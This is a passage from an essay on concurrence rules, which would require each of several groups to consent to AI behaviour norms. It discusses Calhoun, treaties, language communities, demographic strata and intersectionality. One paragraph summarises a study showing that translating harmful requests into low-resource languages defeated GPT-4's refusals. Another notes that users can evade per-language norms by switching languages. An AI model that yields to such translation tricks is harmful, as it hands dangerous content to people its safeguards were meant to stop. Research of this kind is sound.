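# Choosing and gerrymandering the groups whose consent shared AI norms require

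## What a concurrence rule is and why it needs a list of groups

Companies that build AI systems publish documents describing how their models should behave, including what to refuse, how to treat contested subjects, and whose instructions to follow. Anthropic's is called a constitution, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. People with very different convictions use the same models, so some researchers have proposed letting the public help write these norms, and a few companies have run trials. Majority voting, the obvious method, lets a large community decide for a small one. A concurrence rule is meant to prevent this by requiring each of several groups to support a proposal by a set share, usually a majority, before it passes.

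Suppose 62 of 100 voters favour the norm "an AI model should refuse to write jokes about religion". Under majority rule, it passes. Now suppose that 70 of the voters speak one language and 30 speak another, and that the norm needs a majority in both groups. If 56 people in the larger group favour it but only 6 in the smaller group do, the norm fails, even though nobody has changed their vote. If the same 100 people are divided by age instead, it passes again.

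| Division | Group | Members | In favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By language | Larger community | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| By language | Smaller community | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| By age | Under 45 | 50 | 33 | 66% |
| By age | 45 and over | 50 | 29 | 58% |

A partition divides people into groups so that everyone belongs to exactly one. The table shows two partitions of the same electorate. Under a concurrence rule, each group in the partition holds a veto, so it can stop a proposal by withholding its support, however many people in other groups are in favour. In the smaller language community, 15 refusals out of 30 are enough to deny the norm a majority, so 15 voters can stop what the other 85 want. A defender of the rule would say it exists to give this protection, while a critic would call it minority rule. Which description fits depends largely on whether the 30 people really are a group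 with something of its own at stake.

It helps to have one number for how a proposal fares across a partition. Max-min agreement is the proposal's support in the group that likes it least. If s₁, s₂, …, sₖ are the shares agreeing in each of k groups, then

max-min agreement = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ).

The joke norm has a max-min agreement of 20% when the partition is by language and 58% when it is by age. (The "max" refers to the next step, choosing the proposal whose minimum is highest.) The overall share in favour is an average of the group shares weighted by group size, which for the language partition is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. An average is never below its smallest term, so a proposal with majority support in every group also has majority support overall. A concurrence rule with majority thresholds can therefore differ from majority rule only by blocking proposals that majority rule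 would pass.

### Binding rules and scores

Max-min agreement can also rank proposals without a threshold. Suppose the same two language communities vote on two softer wordings. "Refuse jokes that mock sacred figures" gets 49 of the 70 and 12 of the 30. "Warn the user, then write the joke" gets 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30. The original norm ranks first by overall support with 62 votes, followed by the ban on mockery with 61 and the warning with 60. Max-min agreement reverses this order, with the warning at 60%, the ban on mockery at 40% and the original at 20%.

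If the convener (the body that runs the consultation) has promised to adopt only what a majority of each group supports, the warning is the only wording that can pass. If the convener only ranks the wordings, the ban on mockery still comes second and may well end up in the final text, even though most of the smaller community rejected it. If the warning were not on the ballot, the ban on mockery would rank first, but a convener bound by the promise would adopt nothing.

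Much of the existing software ranks content or displays how much support it has. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes feeds that rank a post highest when both political parties like it, rather than showing people what similar users liked, as feeds usually do. It also describes Polis, an open-source consultation platform that clusters participants by how they voted and displays each cluster's support for each comment. Neither design lets a group stop a decision. A score becomes a rule only when someone with authority commits to a cut-off and keeps to it.

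That commitment has a second layer, because the company that trains the model is separate from the people it consults. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades consultations by how much power the company hands over. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 the public's output informs the company, which interprets it as it likes. At level 2 the public produces a finished rule that takes effect by default, though the company may amend or veto it by a procedure fixed beforehand. From level 3 the result binds the company if it is feasible and within the agreed scope. Level 4 adds automatic triggers for holding such votes, and at level 5 the public also controls how and when they happen. A group veto inside a level 1 process therefore stops only a recommendation, and the company can still adopt what the group vetoed.

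### What AI developers do now

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives any outside group a binding vote on its document. Both consult, and both keep the decision.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers for their feedback and expect the text to change in important ways, but they describe no vote on those changes. Anthropic makes its decisions through its own official processes, subject to outside constraints such as regulation, and those processes "get the final say" when the company, the businesses that build on Claude and the users disagree about safety. Critics have asked for fairly little. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic commit to at least consulting Amanda Askell, one of the two lead authors, and the latest Claude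 Opus model about any change, and to saying publicly if it overrides either. It explicitly rejects the familiar rule most like a concurrence rule, that three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment to the United States Constitution. A commentator at Lawfare, a publication on law and security, left open whether outside examiners of the document will ever have meaningful authority to amend it.

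Anthropic has also tried something closer to public drafting. In its 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment, a roughly representative sample of the American public proposed and rated principles for a model. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic removed duplicates, adjusted the wording slightly, trained a research model on the result, and later used one of the clauses to train a deployed model. They say the exercise informed development, wording that corresponds to level 1.

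For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec. It found that they largely agreed with the Spec and adopted changes where they did not. In October 2026 it published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganises the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Users therefore have a good deal of say over their own conversations but no vote, individually or as groups, on the boundaries.

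### Calhoun's case against the numerical majority

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and twice vice-president of the United States, made the classic argument for requiring each group's consent in *A Disquisition on Government*. He completed it shortly before his death in 1850, and it opens *Union and Liberty* (1992), a collection of his writings.

Calhoun argues that people feel what affects them directly more strongly than what affects others, so anyone who holds power will tend to use it for their own side. He thought elections were indispensable, but although they make officials answer to voters, they only move control from the officials to whichever voters form the majority. That would be enough if everyone had the same interests, since a law that hurt one person would hurt all. But interests differ, and groups with different interests bargain until some of them together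 form a majority. That coalition then has the same motive to exploit everyone else that a king would have. Its size doesn't protect the others, because each of its members has that motive.

His main example is public money. Even a government that taxes everyone equally must spend the proceeds on somebody, and officials, contractors and suppliers receive more than others do. This splits the community into net payers and net recipients, and the recipients gain from every increase in taxes and spending. He also doubts that a written constitution would solve the problem, because the minority would read its limits strictly, the majority would read them loosely, and only the majority could enforce its reading.

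Calhoun wanted government to take the opinion of each interest separately, "through its own majority", and to act only with the consent of each, so that any one of them could block action. He called this the concurrent majority. The numerical majority, by contrast, counts the whole community together as though it had a single interest. Calhoun's argument has modern defenders with no stake in his own causes. Salter (2015), in *Calhoun’s concurrent majority as a generality norm*, treats the concurrent majority as a practical way to secure a principle from the economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton, that democratic government should not discriminate between groups of citizens.

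A concurrence rule risks deadlock. Calhoun replied that fear of anarchy would push the interests to compromise, and that habits of compromise would in time turn into real fellow feeling. Rice (1991), in *John C. Calhoun*, finds this reply contrived because, by Calhoun's own account, people always live under some government and so would not actually fear anarchy. The weaker side would instead fear that the numerical majority might take its power back, and the stronger side would resent every concession. The reply is even weaker for AI norms, because when a group blocks a norm, the model keeps behaving as the developer's existing text prescribes. This suits some groups and hurts others, so the pressure to compromise falls mainly on those who dislike the developer's default.

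### Whom Calhoun's list left out

Calhoun wanted to give a veto to each portion of the community that government action might affect "unequally and injuriously". Somebody has to identify those portions before the voting starts, and he offered no neutral procedure for doing so. He conceded that a complete list might be impossible, but thought the consent of "a few great and prominent interests only" would largely suffice, because so many people would then have to agree that too few would be left to be worth plundering. The university lecture notes *Notes on John C. Calhoun, A Disquisition on Government* point out that he exposed the fiction of a single national interest while assuming that the smaller interests were homogeneous, so that their members could safely trust their own majority, and that every citizen clearly belonged to one. The historian Louis Hartz, whom Rice quotes, remarked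 that Calhoun had "silently drawn a few lines", since nothing in the argument itself prevents extending the veto to every individual.

Calhoun recognized that a list of groups could be wrong. As Rice reads him, he thought the framers of 1787 had designed their institutions around a conflict between large and small states. He thought this conflict soon stopped being the one that mattered, and that the mismatch made the real division worse. His remedy was a new list of two groups, the North and the South. In a companion work, he proposed that each choose its own executive, who could veto the other executive and Congress.

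That partition treats the South as one interest, but only voters could speak for it, and enslaved people had no vote. In Calhoun's South Carolina they made up more than half the population, so the "majority" that would have given or refused the state's consent was a minority of the people living there. Calhoun had defended slavery in the Senate as "a positive good", and a Southern veto would have protected slaveholders from any national majority that turned against them. Rice accepts that Calhoun may have invented the theory for this reason, but argues that its insights are worth keeping.

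The point about majorities holds regardless of who made it, but the reassurance about short lists is wrong. The census of 1850 counted about 3.2 million enslaved people, a group easily large enough to be worth plundering. Being left off the list can also be worse than living under plain majority rule, because a listed group that profits from the treatment of an unlisted one can veto any relief.

### Four ways to draw up the list

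Anyone who wants a concurrence rule for AI norms has to say whose consent counts, which Calhoun did not do. There are four proposed answers. One is to count nations or language communities, which already exist as publics with their own debates and institutions. Another is to count demographic strata, groups defined by a recorded attribute such as age, sex, religion or education. A more recent proposal is to let an algorithm find opinion clusters, groups of people who voted alike on a set of statements. Polis does this, then computes group-aware consensus on a statement by multiplying together the estimated support for it in each cluster. The last is to fix no groups and give any set of people who agree with each other a blocking power that grows with their share of the population.

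## The case for counting nations or language communities

A convener who counts nations can use an existing list instead of running an algorithm or a survey to identify the groups. The United Nations has 193 member states, and governments agree on the list apart from a few contested cases. Diplomats settled it for other reasons long before anyone proposed a norm for AI, so critics would have little basis for accusing the convener of choosing the groups to suit the result.

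Nations also have officials who can consent on their behalf. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a country without presenting special authorization, and the commitment survives a change of government unless the new one withdraws. Groups such as women under 45, or people who voted alike in an online consultation, have no such officials. Their members can each answer a question, but nobody can accept one clause on their behalf in return for a change to another. Without negotiators, these groups can't reach the compromises that Calhoun expected vetoes to produce.

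Finally, a nation can put a norm into practice. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and much of the treaty relies on national institutions. Within the limits of its own legal system, each party must provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. It must ensure that the people affected get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. It must also have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance.

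States can also regulate private developers, although the treaty gives them some choice about how. The Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three declarations in which the EU says it will apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act, Norway says it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". A vote among age groups might well produce a better norm than any of these governments would, but the groups would have to ask a government or the developer to put it into effect.

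### How AI agreements count states

The Council of Europe's treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's 46 member states. Three of 46 is a low threshold, but the treaty has not yet met it. In late October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, 15 of them member states, but only one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the EU, in May. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

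No signatory has a veto at this stage. If the United States never ratifies, any five willing signatories can still go ahead, provided that three are member states. They bind only themselves. Treaties generally avoid the problem that worried Calhoun because they create no new obligations for states that don't consent. But a norm trained into a single model for the whole world also reaches people in countries that rejected it, unless the developer makes the model behave differently there.

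Changing the treaty is much harder than starting it. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe, must approve an amendment, and then every party must accept it. Each party therefore has a veto, and a parliament can block a change by never voting on it. The parties must also agree unanimously before the Committee can invite a state to join if it took no part in drafting the treaty. To leave, a party need only give written notice and wait a little over three months.

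These rules count "parties", and a party can be almost any size. The EU has 27 member countries and about 450 million people, but none of the 27 has signed separately. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which together have only about 160,000 inhabitants, have all signed and could supply the three member states that the treaty needs. If they, the EU and Japan were the first five to ratify, San Marino could block an amendment that the other four wanted.

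The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, counts nations without giving any of them a veto. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly appoints them by a vote in which each state counts once. The founding resolution asks for geographical and gender balance, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. This cap limits each nation to 5% of the seats, so India and China, which together have about a third of the world's people, can have at most a tenth. That would be a severe distortion in a parliament, but the panel assesses evidence and doesn't make rules, so the cap serves mainly to stop a few countries with many AI researchers from filling it.

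### One state's veto in the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human control. Most of the talks have been held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that 128 countries have ratified. The treaty's fifth review conference set up an expert group that has worked on the subject ever since, according to the *Final report* (2025) from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection is enough to stop a decision. This rule is still slightly easier to satisfy than the Council of Europe's rule for amendments, because a state that stays silent lets a decision through.

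The seventh review conference tested that rule in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The states counted in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the conference, make up 77% of the treaty's membership if all 98 belong to it. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to the Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

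Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text from draft to draft for the advocacy group Lex International. The text began the week as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night the supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still included a commitment to negotiate and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

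So the states agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, and left open whether any of it will be binding. Russia had also used its veto on procedure. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and Reuters reports that its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

Calhoun meant the veto to protect against plunder, but in Geneva two of the most heavily armed states in the world used it to preserve their own freedom of action. Deadlock suited them because, without a new treaty, governments can still develop these weapons within existing law.

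The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, defended the outcome as a significant achievement and evidence that diplomacy can still deliver in a divided world. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. A better argument for consensus is that no vote in Geneva could have bound Russia or the United States, since a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The majority therefore lost only a strong text that its own members could have adopted, and perhaps some pressure on other states to follow.

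The majority can still write that text in another forum. In 1997, governments that had failed to get a ban on anti-personnel mines under the same weapons convention concluded a separate treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Some observers and former military officials now recommend a similar route for autonomous weapons, according to Chronicle.lu. People whose proposal fails in an AI developer's consultation have a similar option only if another developer is willing to adopt the proposal.

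### Language communities as groups

A norm with the same wording everywhere can have different effects in different languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one of the translations, compared with about 1% when they asked in English. Models have changed a great deal since, but the result illustrates how Zulu speakers can have an interest in a safety norm that English speakers don't share. Similarly, the norm "Address the user respectfully" changes little in a model's English, but in Japanese or Korean it affects the choice of verb forms in almost every sentence.

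John Stuart Mill made an older, political argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Where people read and speak different languages, he wrote, "the united public opinion, necessary to the working of representative government, cannot exist." They read different newspapers and hear different speeches, so they don't know what the others think or why. Mill concluded that the borders of states should roughly follow those of nationalities. They often don't, and in those cases his argument favours counting language communities rather than states. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, and a norm for how a model writes Spanish affects people in both Bogotá and Madrid. Kurdish speakers live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and are a minority in all four.

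Belgium uses a concurrence rule of this kind. Its constitution divides the members of parliament into a Dutch and a French language group, and certain laws, including any that move the boundaries between the language regions, need a majority in each group as well as two thirds of the votes cast. The rule is workable partly because there are only two groups and a member's constituency usually determines which one they belong to. Belgium's third official language, German, has fewer than 100,000 speakers there. They have no group of their own in the federal parliament, and the members elected where they live belong to the French group.

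X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, groups people by language for another purpose. It shows a note when raters who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. A single model for everyone would mainly reflect disagreements within the largest group of raters, which may mean little to other groups, so X also runs separate models for different language communities. A note in Japanese needs agreement between Japanese raters who tend to differ, but it doesn't need the approval of Portuguese speakers, so no language community has a veto over another.

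An AI developer could copy that arrangement and let each language community set the norms for the model's behaviour in its own language. Wikipedia already works somewhat like this, with language editions that make many of their own rules. The English edition, for example, accepts some copyrighted images that the German edition rejects, relying on the American doctrine of fair use. The arrangement avoids deadlock, but a few people can take over a small community, as a group of nationalist administrators did in the Croatian edition, which they controlled for years, until 2020. Users can also get around a norm by switching languages. If a model will explain something in Swedish that it refuses to explain in Danish, a Dane can ask in Swedish. Separate norms therefore suit manners and humour much better than dangerous information, for which the communities would have to agree on one rule.

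If language communities must agree to shared norms, someone has to decide which communities count. *Ethnologue*, the standard catalogue, lists more than 7,000 living languages, and nobody proposes giving each one a veto. It also reports that 23 of them account for more than half of the world's population, so even a generous cut-off at 23 groups would leave out billions of people. The catalogue also depends on judgement. Linguists can describe Croatian and Serbian as varieties of one language, while most of their speakers and both governments say that they are two.

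People who speak several languages cause a different problem, since a partition puts each person in only one group. Suppose 100 people vote on a norm. Those in favour are 24 of the 40 who speak only language A, 12 of the 30 who speak only language B, and 21 of the 30 who speak both.

| Where the bilingual voters count | Support in group A | Support in group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 45 of 70 (64%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | Fails |
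| With B | 24 of 40 (60%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | Passes |
| With both | 45 of 70 (64%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | Passes |

The convener can decide the outcome by choosing which group to count the bilingual voters in. Counting them in both lets 30 people vote twice, and the groups no longer partition the voters. Asking for their first language gives a definite answer for most people, but not for those who grew up with two.

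English is the hardest case. Roughly 1.5 billion people speak it, and only about a quarter of them learned it as their first language. A programmer in Lagos might have grown up speaking Yoruba but use AI models entirely in English. If the convener groups people by first language, she has a say over how the model behaves in Yoruba but not in English. If the convener groups them by the language they use with AI, she joins people in Manchester and Manila who share a language but follow different news and live under different laws, so Mill's argument does not apply to the group. For English, at least, nations look like the better division. A convener could reasonably split English speakers by country while keeping Japanese speakers, for example, as one group.

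### Unequal populations, unelected governments and peoples without a state

A rule that requires every nation's consent gives Liechtenstein the same veto as India, which has over 35,000 times as many people. Defenders reply that a veto protects the nation that holds it, and that it would be odd for protection to depend on population. Liechtenstein can refuse a common rule, but it can't make India do anything. This reply holds only if the other nations can go ahead without the one that refuses, as with a new treaty. If they all have to live with a single text, 40,000 people can keep in place a norm that hurts a billion.

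For most EU laws, including the AI Act of 2024, the Council needs the votes of 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. This compromise prevents small countries from outvoting the large ones, and the three largest from blocking a law without a fourth. But it is no longer a concurrence rule, since Malta can lose even if every Maltese voter opposes the law. If Malta kept a veto, a few hundred thousand people could block a law, and giving every state a vote also gives regions a reason to become states. Counting languages makes the inequality worse, since Mandarin has around a billion speakers and many of the languages in *Ethnologue* have fewer than a thousand.

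A more serious difficulty is that some governments do not speak for their people, while the case for counting nations depends on officials who can commit them. Russia's officials can commit Russia, but they may not express what Russians want. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the country's elections fake in the title of a resolution, *Fake 'elections' in Russia and its destabilising attacks on Europe*. Elected governments have a milder form of the problem, because few of them won office on their views about AI, and a large company may have advisers in several national delegations at once.

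One reply is to count only some governments. The Council of Europe's treaty does this in part. Its parties may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council membership for seriously breaching the Council's principles, and they control which outsiders are invited to join. But excluding a government also denies its people a voice, when they may already have less say than anyone else, and the state is then not bound by the norm.

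A convener could also bypass governments and ask the people of each country directly, by polling a random sample or holding a citizens' assembly. This would suit a company consulting the public about its model, since the company, not a ministry, will carry out the result. It would also show whether national publics want different things from AI, which governments' positions can't. But it gives up most of what made nations attractive, because a sample of 1,000 Brazilians can't negotiate or sign an agreement, and no Brazilian court will enforce its answer. The recognised list of countries would still be useful, but a convener could equally use it to make sure that a single worldwide sample includes every country. The same limits apply to language communities, which have academies and broadcasters but no government, so the only way to learn whether they consent is to ask their speakers.

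Some peoples have no state to represent them. Kurds number in the tens of millions and have no seat at the UN. The UN puts the world's indigenous population at about 476 million, spread over some 90 countries. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has a government, courts and regulators, but it is not a UN member. States can answer that they represent everyone on their territory and can consult minorities before they commit. Under the UN's Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), states should consult indigenous peoples and seek their free, prior and informed consent to laws that may affect them. But the declaration isn't binding, and it relies on the same governments from which these peoples may need protection to seek that consent.

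Counting languages would help some groups. Kurdish speakers would gain a voice across four borders, provided that the convener treats the main varieties of Kurdish as one language. It would not help Taiwan, because most people there speak Mandarin and would be counted in a group about forty times their number. It also would not help the many indigenous people in the Americas and Australia who now speak only English, Spanish or Portuguese, often because a state suppressed their grandparents' language. A convener could cover more of these cases by listing both nations and languages, but a Kurd in Turkey would then belong to two groups, one of which might veto what the other had accepted.

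## The case for counting demographic strata

Requiring the consent of nations or language groups doesn't protect people who are outvoted or excluded within them. In 1959, two thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum rejected giving women the vote in federal elections. Switzerland already had a territorial safeguard, since a constitutional amendment needs a majority of the cantons as well as a majority of the voters. But this didn't help women, who couldn't vote on the question in any canton and didn't get the federal vote until 1971. Counting consent by sex would have shown that women's consent was missing.

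Laws and customs have long used sex, race and religion to decide who could vote, own property or hold office. Strata built on these attributes therefore include many of the people with good reason to distrust a majority. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that people in different social positions know different things. She says that hearing from all of them corrects the dominant group's biases and gives everyone a better idea of what a policy will do. She also thought that supposedly neutral rules often express the dominant group's norms, as the commentary *Politics of Difference and Nationalism* explains. For example, a norm requiring a model to correct users' grammar looks neutral, but the model may treat the ordinary speech of African American English speakers as mistakes.

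The argument from knowledge is a stronger case for giving a group a place in the discussion than for giving it a veto. Young defended group vetoes in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), but only for oppressed groups and only over policies that affect them directly, such as reproductive rights for women. These limits matter because giving every stratum a veto can block new harms but also keeps existing ones in place. In the 1959 Swiss vote, requiring a majority of each sex would not have helped women, because the men would have vetoed women's suffrage.

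Anyone can also compare strata with a census, so if women are half the population but only 40% of a sample, the shortfall is obvious. Strata can be defined before anyone votes on the proposal, and a convener who announces the age bands in advance can't redraw them to suit the result. Opinion clusters, by contrast, don't exist until people have voted on something.

### The first full trial on AI policy

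Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested whether a policy could win support in every stratum. OpenAI funded the work through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The team wrote three policies for AI assistants, on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. All participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, which supplies paid survey participants.

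Each run began with an online dialogue among 250 to 300 people. They gave their age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, read some background material, and answered open questions, such as how an assistant should handle a vaccine question on which doctors disagree. They then voted on each other's answers. Because there were hundreds of answers, each person voted on a small share of them, and a machine-learning model predicted the remaining votes.

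The team ranked the answers by max-min agreement across the strata, so an answer that appealed to everyone except Republicans would rank low. GPT-4 summarised the highest-ranked answers and drafted 30 to 40 clauses. To check that a clause reflected what people had written, the software found the answer that best supported it, scored from 0 to 1 how strongly that answer implied the clause, and multiplied the score by the answer's max-min agreement. One clause, about linking to reputable medical sources, scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The organisers then picked 7 to 15 clauses by hand.

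Next, experts from the organisers' networks revised the draft. The medical policy had told assistants to rely on "trusted sources" without saying which ones, so doctors suggested a ranking, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. In a second dialogue, 250 to 300 people raised objections, and the organisers revised the text again. About 1,000 people then read the policy along with arguments for and against it, and voted on each clause and then on the whole. A run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

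| Policy | Participants in all stages | Overall support | Lowest support in any stratum | Where support was lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | 75% | 70% | Women; Black people; non-religious people; people with no more than a high school education |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | 81% | 75% | Religious people who are not Christian |
| Vaccine information | 1,600 | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

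All three policies would have passed a concurrence rule that required two-thirds support in each of the 19 strata. The team drew the strata so that each contained at least 100 people. At that size, sampling error could move a 70% result by about nine points either way, which still leaves a majority. The vaccine result is the most impressive, because 87% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported the same text on a subject that had bitterly divided the parties.

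But the process was designed to find such a text. The organisers started from answers that already had broad support and dropped the rest, so the trial shows that Americans from different strata can agree on a set of guidelines, but provides little evidence about the questions on which they disagree. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the process doesn't directly handle cases where no consensus exists and somebody must still decide. One of the most popular clauses on vaccines, with 94% support, requires the assistant always to suggest consulting a medical professional. The doctors' ranking of sources, which requires a real choice, had 64% support and was one of the least popular clauses in the medical policy.

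No stratum had a veto at any stage. If a stratum was predicted to dislike an answer, that answer could rank lower in the first stage, but the organisers still chose the clauses. They set no minimum for the final vote, so 30% support among Republicans would have been embarrassing but would not have blocked a policy. OpenAI had also said when it launched the programme that it did not intend the experiments to be binding.

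Konya and colleagues were themselves uneasy about max-min agreement, because it ignores the size of the strata and depends entirely on the least favourable one. They proposed a weighted average that a convener can adjust. If aⱼ is the agreement in stratum j, sⱼ is that stratum's share of the population, and b is the lowest agreement in any stratum, then

score = Σ wⱼaⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = e^(α(b − aⱼ)) × sⱼ^β.

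Raising α gives more weight to strata with low agreement, and raising β gives more weight to large ones. For example, 80% of the larger language community and 20% of the smaller one supported the norm on religious jokes. With α = 0 and β = 1, the norm's score is the overall share, 62%. With β = 0 and a very large α, it approaches the max-min figure of 20%. With β = 0 and α = 2, it is about 34%, so the smaller community lowers the score considerably but can't determine it alone. The score would be a reasonable way to rank norms, but any setting that lets high support in one stratum offset low support in another gives up the guarantee that a veto provides.

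### What later projects did with strata

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that promotes public input into AI, has since used the same tools worldwide. Its *Global Dialogues* recruit participants through Prolific and run on Remesh, the platform that Konya's team used. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that seven rounds had involved more than 6,000 people in 70 countries by the end of 2025. Its *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on an eighth round, which asked 1,041 people how societies should share the wealth that AI creates.

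In these dialogues, strata mainly determine who gets invited. Prolific matches each region's share of the sample to its share of the world's population. In regions where it has plenty of participants, it also stratifies them by sex and country, but where they are scarce, it accepts them first come, first served. Some AI companies and governments have promised to consider the project's consultations, but none has agreed to drop a policy because one stratum opposes it.

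Strata also serve as a measure of how well a sample matches the population. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, compares each stratum's share of a sample, pᵢ, with its share of the population, qᵢ:

index = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

A sample with 40% women from a population with 50% scores 0.9, because a tenth of the sample would have to be women instead of men to match the population. The seven rounds averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but 0.34 for country, gender and age combined. That combination produces 2,699 strata, far more than the roughly 1,000 people in a round, so even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 would score only about 0.79.

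The Collective Intelligence Project has more recently begun to use strata to test AI models. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a test in which a model receives a profile, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and some of that group's real survey answers, then must predict the distribution of the group's answers to a new question. This is a sensible check on models meant to simulate the public. Letting a model vote on behalf of strata too small to sample would be risky, because a group's veto would then depend on the model's predictions about the group.

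Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have proposed representing people individually instead of by stratum. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent interviews one person and then argues for that person in a discussion with other agents. The agents write under aliases, which removes the cues of gender and status that give some people more influence in a meeting. But agents had more influence when their users told them to write at length or be less cooperative, which created a new inequality. The system also doesn't help a minority whose agents speak as much as the others and still lose.

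### People who belong to several strata

The 19 strata in Konya's trial came from six partitions, one for each attribute, so a typical participant counted in six strata and their refusal lowered support in all six. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that overlapping groups can't be combined with the weighted average that works for a partition. Averaging all 19 figures would count most people six times and give extra weight to those in small strata.

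A concurrence rule avoids this problem because it never adds the strata together, but it can still miss people who share two attributes. Suppose 100 people vote on a norm that needs a majority of women, of men, of religious people and of non-religious people.

| | Religious | Not religious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 of 25 (20%) | 24 of 25 (96%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Men | 24 of 25 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
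| Total | 29 of 50 (58%) | 39 of 50 (78%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

The norm passes in all four strata, although four out of five religious women reject it. If the norm concerns how a model talks about headscarves, these women may be the people it affects most.

A federal court in Missouri applied much the same logic as this rule in 1976. Five Black women had sued General Motors because its policy of laying off the most recent hires first had cost Black women their jobs. The court would not let them combine race and sex in one claim. It noted that the company had hired women for years, but those women were white. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case in 1989 to introduce the term intersectionality, for disadvantages that appear only when two attributes combine. AI systems can produce them too. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software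 for guessing sex from a photograph was wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women but for less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

The obvious remedy is to cross the attributes, so that religious women become a group of their own. This also turns the strata back into a partition, since each person has exactly one combination. But the number of groups multiplies. Konya's team used five age bands, two genders, and three categories each for religion, race, education and party. Crossing them gives

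5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 810 groups.

The final vote had about 1,000 participants, so the 810 crossed groups would have averaged just over one member each, and many would have had none. Getting 100 people into each group would take at least 81,000 participants and cost around half a million dollars at the trial's rate per person. Adding disability as a yes-or-no attribute would raise the number of uncrossed strata from 19 to 21, but would double the number of crossed groups to 1,620.

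A convener could cross only the attributes whose combination seems to matter. Crossing just race and gender would have given Konya's team 20 strata instead of 19. But the stratum of Black women would have had only about 75 people in the final vote, fewer than the team's minimum of 100. The convener must also guess which combination will matter, and a wrong guess leaves some group in the same position as the religious women in the table.

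### Who chooses the attributes

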